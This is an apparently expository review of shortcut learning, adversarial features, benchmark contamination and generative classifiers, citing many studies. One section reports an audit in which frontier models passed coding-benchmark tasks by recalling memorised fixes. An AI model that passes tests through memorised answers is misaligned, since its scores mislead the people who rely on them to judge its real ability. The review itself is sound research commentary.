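BagNets scored high with patches much smaller than the images, which were 224 by 224 pixels. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels for 87.6% of test images. This top-five accuracy was 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about the same as that of AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning popular in image recognition. A standard ResNet-50, which can combine information from the whole image, reaches about 93%.

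BagNets average the evidence from image patches, so Brendel and Bethge could check which patches decided a label. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, from human fingers against a greenish background. People who photograph a tench are usually holding it as a trophy, so fingers are good evidence on this benchmark. The classifiers recognised book jackets by their text and confused them with T-shirts and websites that also had text. They misclassified one photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the photograph also contained green cucumber pieces with apple-like edges.

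A standard network, VGG-16, made the same mistake with the cleaver, and other tests suggest that it also relied heavily on local evidence. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images so that their local patterns remained but the objects lost their overall shape. This made the objects much harder for people to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered parts of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if the parts are far enough apart, the changes in evidence from covering each one add up exactly to the change from covering them all. This was nearly true for VGG-16 when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks.

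The BagNet scores show that a network can do well on ImageNet without any rule about how the parts of an object fit together, so a good score is weak evidence that a network has learned one. These results do not imply that all image networks work like BagNets. The scrambling method does not work for deeper designs such as ResNet, and covering small areas affected those networks less.

### Texture and shape

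Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested how networks classify images when local evidence and overall shape conflict. They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks chose among 16 categories. The percentages below count only answers that matched the shape or the texture, because many images were hard to recognise and produced other answers.

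| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the training data caused this preference by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The shapes mostly survived, but the textures no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, so its design did not prevent it from using shape. Small patches were also much less useful on these images. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct label in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

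The network that relied on shape also coped better with almost every kind of image distortion tested. On the ordinary benchmark, however, its highest-scoring label was correct for only 60.2% of images, compared with 76.1% for the standard network, partly because its training had included no ordinary photographs. A leaderboard based on such photographs would still have ranked the more robust network far below the standard one. Another network, trained on both kinds of image and then briefly on ordinary photographs alone, reached 76.7%, slightly above the standard network. A network could therefore use a more human-like rule without losing benchmark accuracy, but the benchmark alone gave little reason to look for that rule.

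In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion about texture. They point out that the mixed images spread the texture across the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape to work with. The textures also contained pieces of shape, such as outlines of whole chairs. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards judging by shape.

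Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy is left. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 by 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts such as a head or a wheel. The figures below give accuracy on the altered images as a share of each classifier's accuracy on unaltered ones.

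| | Texture smoothed | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mostly on local shape, and that the earlier experiment made this look like a preference for texture. Modern training reduced this dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP's results were closest to people's. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture.

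The new test has weaknesses too. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges that may cause errors for other reasons. Some modern training methods cover or cut up images in similar ways, which may prepare networks for the test. A ResNet-50 had also already classified most of the test images with high confidence.

The two experiments test different things, so a network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict and still perform fairly well when texture is missing. Both behaviors are consistent with the BagNet results, because a small patch shows both texture and local shape. The claim that older networks relied more on local detail than people do has held up better than the narrower claim about texture.

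### Predictive features that people do not use

People can recognise grass, fingers and elephant skin in an image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks also learn predictive patterns that people cannot see, and that adversarial attacks exploit them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

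E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst alteration δ within the stated limit:

E[minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful. The earlier feature, which is always 0.01 or −0.01 and always matches the label, is non-robust if an attacker can shift it by 0.02. Ordinary training reduces the loss by using any useful feature, and nothing in the loss favours the robust ones.

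To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels. They took a training image, such as a dog, and altered it very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as something else, such as a cat. They then stored the altered image with the label "cat", though to a person it still looked like a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

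In one version, the new labels were random. The new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In the other version, every image in a category got the same new label, so all dogs were labeled cats, for instance. A network that learned what dogs look like would then call every normal dog a cat, but the new network still classified 43.7% of the normal photographs correctly.

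Only the faint alterations linked the images to those correct answers. For the network to perform this well, similar patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the patterns are real properties of the data, which a network can use to raise its test score even though no person would use them.

They also tried the reverse by building a training set that mostly contained features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with both good accuracy and good robust accuracy. A similar set based on an ordinary network's features gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. This suggests that vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method and the network's design. It also gives another reason why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar data will probably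 learn the same faint features, so changing those features will fool both.

### Objections to the experiment

Several researchers published replies, and some reran parts of the experiment. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that a small alteration can contain faint traces of features that people use. For example, an attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a cat might add a hint of cat ears. He found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the other version for this reason. In that version, the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer on normal photographs, so relying on them would lower test accuracy.

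*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can generalise from a completely mislabeled training set even when the images are unaltered. Wallace argues that the original experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on such mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which often gives the correct label on normal photographs. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as support for their view, since the second network can benefit only if the first one's features are truly predictive.

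Nakkiran (2019) raised the most substantial objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He designed an attack that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still give the right answer. When each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels, the standard attack fooled its target 99.6% of the time and a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. His attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time.

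Nakkiran then repeated the mislabeling experiment with both attacks, giving every image the next label in the list. He tested the resulting network on normal photographs and measured how often it gave the correct label and how often it gave the next one. It would give the next label if it had learned from the visible objects.

| Attack used to alter the training images | Correct label | Next label in the list |
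|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His alterations therefore contained almost nothing that helps with normal photographs. They exploit quirks of a single trained network, which he calls bugs. The first row also qualifies the original result, because with this kind of alteration the network followed the visible objects more often than the faint patterns. With another kind of limit on the alteration, it followed the faint patterns more often (33.2% against 27.3%).

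Nakkiran also built a problem that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple rule can resist an attacker who shifts every pixel by up to 0.9. A network that had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data, so overfitting caused the fragility.

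Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs and say they never meant to deny it. They still claim that removing the bugs will not be enough while networks keep using predictive but fragile features. The replies do not refute this weaker claim, and it is the one that matters for benchmarks, because fragile features, unlike the bugs, raise test accuracy.

It is less clear what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of features that people do use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which these features are as useful as natural ones only if a network can learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created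 Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which depend on the weights of one particular network.

### Shortcuts in language tests

Language researchers can check for shortcuts by hiding part of the input. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer depends on how the sentences relate, so the second sentence alone should reveal very little about it. A partial-input baseline is a classifier that sees only the second sentence.

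In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found that a classifier given only the second sentence of each pair was right about 67% of the time on one popular dataset and 53% on another. Guessing would be right roughly a third of the time. Paid writers had written the second sentences to fit a requested label, and they had fallen into habits, such as often using words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. The same check works for other tasks, and Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that produced plausible image captions without using the image.

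A successful partial-input baseline only shows that a shortcut exists in the data, and a model that reads both sentences might still ignore it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to find out what such models do. It targets the rule that the second sentence follows from the first if the first contains all its words. That rule usually works on ordinary examples, but it fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".

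The word-overlap rule gives the right answer in half of the HANS examples and the wrong one in the other half. The models tested on HANS included BERT, a transformer that was among the best language models of the time. BERT did well on the ordinary benchmark, but on HANS it usually labeled the second sentence as following from the first, even when it did not. A filter that ignores word order would have to make this mistake. BERT can represent word order, but few of its training examples for this task required it to.

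These results are for models from 2018 and 2019, and much larger models have since been trained on far more varied text. The method is now more useful than the scores. Someone has to guess the shortcut and write examples where it gives the wrong answer, because a random sample from the original source contains too few such examples to affect the overall score.

### Equal scores, different rules

Rules that behave very differently can also get the same test score. In the calculation at the start of this section, the rule that uses only the intended feature and the rule that relies heavily on the shortcut both have an average error of 4.8%. Where the shortcut misleads, the first rule's error rate is still 4.8%, but the second's is 47%. A developer who saw only the test accuracy would have no reason to prefer either rule.

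D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They trained sets of models that differed only in minor ways, such as their random starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which probe one particular property using chosen inputs, such as blurred photographs or data from a different group of patients. Models with nearly identical scores on the held-out data gave clearly different results on these tests. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, the prediction of clinical risk from health records, and genomics.

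The difference is particularly large on HANS. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data for the same task. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, like the lawyer and the judge, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

The spam filter had the same problem on a small scale, because its training data did not determine how to divide the weight between "winner" and "prize". Training a deep network leaves far more such choices open. Underspecification can occur without an obvious shortcut. It also means that the results of a stress test on one trained model may not hold for the next, even if both are trained with the same data and code.

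### When the answers are in the training data

Current language models are trained on large amounts of public text, which can include the benchmark itself, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has memorized the published answers has a shortcut that works only on the test. Contamination breaks the assumption that held-out test examples are as new to the model as the problems it will be used on.

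OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of one of the most widely used tests of programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported problems from 12 public software projects. A model receives a problem's description and the project's code, and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies automated tests that it cannot see. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

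The auditors examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test, for example, passed only if the fix contained a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

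OpenAI had picked these problems because models often failed on them, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. If a model could not solve any of those 82 without inside information, its highest possible score without that information would be 83.6%, close to the scores developers were already reporting.

Some models had such information. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of these problems required a parameter called "edit_only", which its description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

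To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from its identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes, so some answers could have come from hints in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this, and its staff reviewed the examples it published.

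The audit shows that these models were trained on some of the problems, but not how much of any score came from memory. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, and concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

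The flawed tests and the contamination make each other worse. When a test accepts only one arbitrary function name, a model that remembers the original fix will pass and a good programmer who has not seen it will probably fail, so the benchmark rewards memory over skill. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

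## Whether modelling the whole input prevents shortcuts

A spam filter that only has to predict the label can stop learning once a shortcut gives it the right answers. A generative classifier has to model the whole message given its label, P(x | y), so it still has to account for the rest of the message when a shortcut explains only a few words. Li and colleagues hypothesise that this forces the classifier to learn the intended features too, and that it will then rely most on the features that agree most consistently with the label.

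Modelling the whole input does not guarantee that a classifier will ignore shortcuts. In the earlier calculation with a 90% reliable shortcut, a perfect model of both features gives the best rule for combining them, but that rule still mislabels 15.7% of inputs where the shortcut is wrong. At most, a generative classifier avoids relying on the shortcut more than the data justify.

### How deep generative classifiers label an input

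Naive Bayes models each word separately. An autoregressive model, the design behind most language models, predicts each word from the words before it. If the label comes first, the probability of a text x under label y is

log P(x | y) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

To classify a text, the model computes the text's probability under each label and picks the label that gives the highest. The formula is the same as in naive Bayes, except that each term accounts for the earlier words, which removes double counting. In the "prize winner" example, "prize" is 20 times as likely in spam and adds 3.0 to the log-odds. "Winner" is then certain to follow under both labels, so it adds log(1/1) = 0. The total gives the true odds of 20 to 1, whereas naive Bayes gives 400 to 1.

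For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, the network receives an image with random noise ε added to it, together with the label, and has to predict the noise. To classify a new image, the program adds noise to it, asks the network to predict that noise under each label in turn, and chooses the label y with the smallest average error:

average of ‖predicted noise(noisy image, y) − ε‖²

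This error is used in place of −log P(x | y), which a diffusion model cannot easily compute. A single noise sample gives an unreliable estimate, so Li and colleagues used 100 samples per label on most datasets. Only the comparison between labels matters, so the model does not have to generate good images. Their classifier for hair colour reached 90% accuracy, with both labels weighted equally, while the faces it generated still had obvious flaws.

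### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained these classifiers under the same conditions as their ordinary networks, on the four datasets from the previous section and on FMoW, a set of satellite images. "Harder data" again means the worst group or, for Camelyon17, a new hospital. For FMoW, it means the worst region in later images. "Best remedy" means the highest score among the three existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts.

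| Dataset | Training source: ordinary | Training source: generative | Harder data: ordinary | Harder data: best remedy | Harder data: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

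The generative classifier always did best on the harder data, but its advantage varied a lot. On CelebA it barely beat an ordinary network trained by sampling blond and non-blond people equally often. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, it gained 8 points in the worst group but lost nearly 11 points of average accuracy.

The large gain on Waterbirds depends partly on an image encoder pretrained on other pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple compression method fitted to the dataset, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the ordinary network's score. The same replacement raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%. Model size is unlikely to explain the gain. The diffusion model had 395 million weights and the smallest ordinary image network had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better on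 Waterbirds.

### Testing the explanation

If gradient starvation causes the ordinary network's failure, examples that the shortcut classifies correctly should soon stop influencing its weights. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each example influenced the weights during training. In the discriminative model, the influence of the majority of comments quickly vanished. The influence of toxic comments that mentioned Black people, the minority group in this test, started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had about equal influence throughout training, and it grew slightly over time.

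This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. A generative model can always make a text a little more probable, so its training signal never disappears, even if only phrasing unrelated to toxicity is left to learn.

A second test kept the transformer and its size fixed and changed only what it learned to predict. A model trained to predict the label from the text had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Training it to predict the words of the text as well, with the label at the end, barely changed this (35.4%). Moving the label to the beginning, so that the model learned P(x | y), raised accuracy to 61.4%. Learning to predict the text was therefore not enough to produce the gain. But the ordinary text classifier in the main comparison, which had a different transformer design, scored 53.3%. Changing the design of the discriminative model made a difference of about 18 points, more than twice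 the 8-point gap between the ordinary classifier and the generative one.

### When the generative method wins and when it loses

Li and colleagues built a simpler problem to find out which properties of the data matter. It has one intended feature, one shortcut and 1,024 noise features. The intended feature is normally distributed around +1 for one label and −1 for the other. The shortcut has the correct sign 90% of the time. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical generative method that fits a bell curve to the inputs of each label and assumes that both curves have the same shape. Both methods use a weighted sum of the features.

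When the intended feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, LDA and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall. LDA was almost as accurate where the shortcut was wrong as where it was right, and it gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of training examples. When the standard deviation was 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both overall and where the shortcut was wrong.

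LDA's formula explains the reversal. If the features are uncorrelated within each label, the weight of a feature is the distance between its two averages divided by its variance. For the intended feature this is

2 / 0.15² = 88.9 or 2 / 0.6² = 5.6

so LDA gives it one-sixteenth of the weight in the second case. LDA prefers features that vary little among inputs with the same label. This is the right preference if the intended feature is the most consistent one, and a harmful one otherwise.

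The amount of noise mattered too. With 32 training examples and strong noise, LDA was usually more accurate, both overall and where the shortcut was wrong, because logistic regression used the noise to memorise examples. With weak noise, logistic regression was more accurate both overall and where the shortcut was wrong. At some noise levels in between, logistic regression was more accurate overall but LDA was more accurate where the shortcut was wrong, as on CelebA and CivilComments.

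Generative models' advantage with scarce data also appears in language tasks, as Ng and Jordan's theory would suggest. In *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a generative model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 100 examples per label on one dataset, it was right 50.6% of the time, while five discriminative models scored between 44.1% and 49.3%. With the full training set, it scored 82.2%, while the discriminative models scored between 84.5% and 91.7%.

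### Experiments with the opposite result

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that LDA has an unfair advantage on such artificial data because it can calculate its answer directly from averages and variances. Logistic regression has to search for its weights step by step. They therefore trained two small neural networks in the same way on a similar problem, in which the shortcut again matched the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network had 17,410 weights and the generative one, called MADE, had 18,440.

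The generative network had lower accuracy than the discriminative one, both overall and in the worst group, at every training size, and more data did not fully fix this. As Kasa and colleagues added noise features, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's barely changed. They attribute this to the generative network having to model every feature, including those that a discriminative network can ignore. A pair of small transformers gave similar results.

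In one of the text experiments that followed, a language model rewrote film reviews in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. Slang was paired with positive reviews in up to 90% of the training data, but the style was random at test time. After training with the strongest shortcut, BERT, a discriminative transformer, was right about 27% of the time in its worst group, while GPT-2, an autoregressive model used here as a generative classifier, was almost always wrong in its own. On CivilComments, the pretrained versions of BERT and GPT-2 scored 44.8% and 32.8% in the worst group.

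Kasa and colleagues treat the text results as weaker evidence than those from the small networks, because BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and pretraining. The small networks also have a limitation.

### One bell curve for a shortcut with two peaks

The following explanation is this reference's own calculation, and neither paper tests it. Suppose a shortcut is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Among plus inputs, its values form two separate peaks, with 90% at +1 and 10% at −1. MADE describes each feature with a single bell curve, given the label and the features before it. The shortcut is independent of the other features once the label is known, so those features cannot help MADE tell the two peaks apart. The best single curve for plus inputs has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the curve for minus inputs is its mirror image. The evidence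 from the shortcut is then

correct value: log (0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

with one bell curve per label: 2 × 0.8 / 0.36 = 4.44

The generative classifier counts the shortcut about twice, much as naive Bayes did with "prize" and "winner". With an intended feature of standard deviation 0.6, the error rates become:

| Model of the shortcut | Average error | Error where the shortcut is right | Error where the shortcut is wrong |
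|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks (correct) | 2.5% | 1.0% | 15.7% |
| One bell curve | 3.8% | 0.1% | 37% |

LDA has the same limitation, since it also fits a single bell curve to each label. The mistake is harmless in the case where Li and colleagues found that LDA won. At a standard deviation of 0.15, the intended feature provides so much evidence that doubling the shortcut's share almost never changes the label, but at 0.6 it often does.

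This may explain only part of the disagreement between the two studies on artificial data. The peaks in Kasa and colleagues' data are spread out, which reduces the overcounting by an amount that depends on the spread. The limitation also cannot explain why MADE did so badly with many noise features, because a single bell curve describes each of those features perfectly. A more likely cause is that small errors in estimating many useless features add up. Giving MADE two bell curves per feature would be a simple way to test how much the overcounting matters.

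### Why the results on CivilComments conflict

The bell-curve problem does not arise on CivilComments, where both groups used models that assign a separate probability to every possible next word. Both groups also compared putting the label before the text, which makes the model a generative classifier, with putting it after. A model with the label after the text also learns to predict the words, but it classifies by predicting the label from them.

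| Model | Worst group, label before the text | Worst group, label after the text |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, trained from scratch | 61.4% | 35.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, 30 million weights, from scratch | 27.1% | 52.9% |
| Kasa and colleagues, 120 million weights, from scratch | 36.7% | 54.0% |
| Kasa and colleagues, pretrained GPT-2 | 32.8% | 40.6% |

Pretraining cannot be the main reason for the conflict, which is just as clear between models trained from scratch. When Kasa and colleagues trained both BERT and the generative model from scratch, BERT also did better at every size, although the gap narrowed to about 5 points for the largest models.

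The two groups also used different measures to choose their final models. Li and colleagues used accuracy with toxic and non-toxic comments weighted equally. Kasa and colleagues used a score that weights each label by how common it is. Because nearly 89% of the comments are non-toxic, this score favours models that do well on non-toxic comments, even if they miss many toxic ones.

A different cut-off between the labels could explain part of Li and colleagues' result. A classifier that labels more comments toxic does better on groups of toxic comments but loses average accuracy, and their generative classifier shows this pattern. It compares the probability of the text under each label but ignores how rare toxic comments are, which would shift the log-odds by about 2. Balancing the two labels while training an ordinary network raised its worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 58.1%, with almost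 no loss of average accuracy. That increase is more than half of the generative classifier's gain.

Kasa and colleagues' generative models may have been poorly trained. The smallest had an average accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A program that called every comment non-toxic would get the same scores, so this model probably learned nothing useful, rather than learning a shortcut. Kasa and colleagues used one learning rate and one random seed for all their language models, whereas Li and colleagues tuned several settings of their generative text model. Worst-group scores can also vary widely between training runs, as they did for the 100 copies of BERT tested on sentence pairs.

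Neither paper separates these explanations. Doing so would require training both arrangements several times with the same settings and comparing them at the same average accuracy. Until then, the evidence from text does not favour either side, and the case for generative classifiers rests mainly on evidence from images.

### Adversarial attacks on generative classifiers

Researchers had hoped that generative classifiers would resist adversarial examples. An altered image of a cat should still have a low probability under the label "dog", so the classifier should either keep the right label or detect that no label fits. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested this with "deep Bayes", a version of naive Bayes that replaces the independence assumption with a deep network. The network generates an image from the label and hidden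 variables, which could capture properties such as the slant of a digit.

The generative versions were generally harder to fool than the discriminative ones, but far from safe. When an attacker could shift each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.3, two standard attacks reduced the generative versions' accuracy to between 1.5% and 31%. On photographs of airplanes and frogs, with shifts of up to 0.1, the range was 14% to 66%. Attacks without access to the network's gradients were less successful, so the models' resistance probably did not come merely from obscuring those gradients.

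Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used only two kinds of photograph because their fully generative models labeled fewer than half of the images correctly on the full ten-label dataset, CIFAR-10. They reached about 90% accuracy by giving the generative classifier features from an ordinary pretrained network instead of pixels, and this combined classifier resisted attacks better than the ordinary network alone. They also warned that many recent attacks targeted discriminative networks specifically.

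In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each of the ten digits. Their method, analysis by synthesis, searches for each model's best imitation of the input and picks the digit whose imitation is closest. It labeled 99.0% of unaltered digits correctly. The table gives robust accuracy against the strongest attack they found for each image, under three limits on what the attacker could change.

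| Limit on the alteration | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Analysis by synthesis | Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (straight-line) distance of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Any change to 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network had learned to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel but was weak against the other two kinds of attack. Analysis by synthesis withstood both, but it resisted the per-pixel attack only after Schott and colleagues rounded every pixel to black or white. Rounding also raised an ordinary network's accuracy under that attack from 0% to 64%, so much of the protection came from the rounding.

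Analysis by synthesis also made more reasonable mistakes. The altered images that fooled it were often ones a person would place between two digits, and it did not confidently label noise as a digit. However, it classified only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

### Why success on digits did not carry over to photographs

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) traces the difference to what generative training rewards. A generative model can be seen as a way of compressing images, and a better model needs fewer bits. The paper's model needed 3.53 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, or about 10,800 bits in total. Knowing which of ten labels applies saves at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A model can therefore make almost no use of the label and still score very well by this measure.

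A serious problem for the hypothesis that modelling everything protects against shortcuts is that most of an image may be background, so a generative model that has to account for the whole image can get very little training reward for representing the intended feature. With generative training alone, Fetaya and colleagues' model classified 56.8% of the photographs correctly. Adding a penalty for wrong labels raised this to about 84% but made the model of the images slightly worse. For digits, where the label determines most of the pixels, generative training alone gave 96.9% accuracy.

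They also tested whether the model would reject images that belong to no label as improbable. To make such images, they gradually blended pairs of real images with different labels. For digits, the model accepted every step of the blend for only 0.5% of the pairs. For photographs, it accepted every step for every pair, even though its threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of real test photographs. On average, it assigned the blended photographs a slightly higher probability than real ones.

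An attacker can use these blends to move from one label to another. An attack that started from a real image of the wrong label and moved towards the target image always fooled the photograph model undetected, but never succeeded against the digit model.

To check that the background was responsible, Fetaya and colleagues placed the digits on photographic backgrounds. The same pixels still identified the digit, and accuracy stayed at 98%, but the model now accepted blended images, as it had with photographs.

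They also proved that even a nearly perfect generative model can fail. Suppose almost all inputs with label A lie in a thin shell around a ball, and a few lie inside the ball. Most inputs with label B lie far away, and even fewer of them lie inside the ball. A model that spreads label A evenly over the ball and the shell is almost exactly right in high dimensions, because nearly all the volume is in the shell. With 1,000 dimensions and a shell one-tenth as thick as the ball's radius, less than one part in 10⁴¹ of the volume is inside the ball. But the model then gives label A so little probability inside the ball that it labels every input there B. An attacker can therefore change the model's answer by pushing a typical A input a short distance inwards. The model would not flag the new input as suspicious, because it assigns the new position a higher probability than the old one.

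This rules out a general guarantee for accurate generative models, but particular models can still be robust, as the digit results show.

### Diffusion classifiers and their computing cost

Diffusion models have since made generative classification of photographs much more accurate. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2026) review earlier findings on the robustness of diffusion-based classifiers, including mathematical guarantees against some adversarial attacks. They also cite *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2024), in which Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported that such classifiers rely more on shape than texture and make mistakes similar to people's. Li and colleagues caution that the models in that work had been pretrained on much more data, and that training on noisy images may make a model less sensitive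 to small details. Either could make a model rely more on shape, even if the generative objective had no effect.

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the noise matters. They compared a diffusion classifier with an autoregressive image classifier, which predicts an image from coarse to fine, and with ordinary networks. All were trained on ImageNet photographs, and one test used sketches of the same kinds of object.

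| Classifier | Accuracy on photographs, 100 labels | Accuracy on sketches | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 4.1 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/32) | 91.9% | 55.2% | 15.3 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 415,056 |
| Improved autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% | 4,649 |

The diffusion classifier handled sketches better than ResNet-50, but the autoregressive classifier did much worse than either. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robustness probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from modelling P(x | y) itself. But the two generative classifiers also differ in other ways. The autoregressive one first converts an image into a grid of codes, and a change to the image too small to notice altered 69% of them, which could also make it fragile. The sketch test used only about ten images per label.

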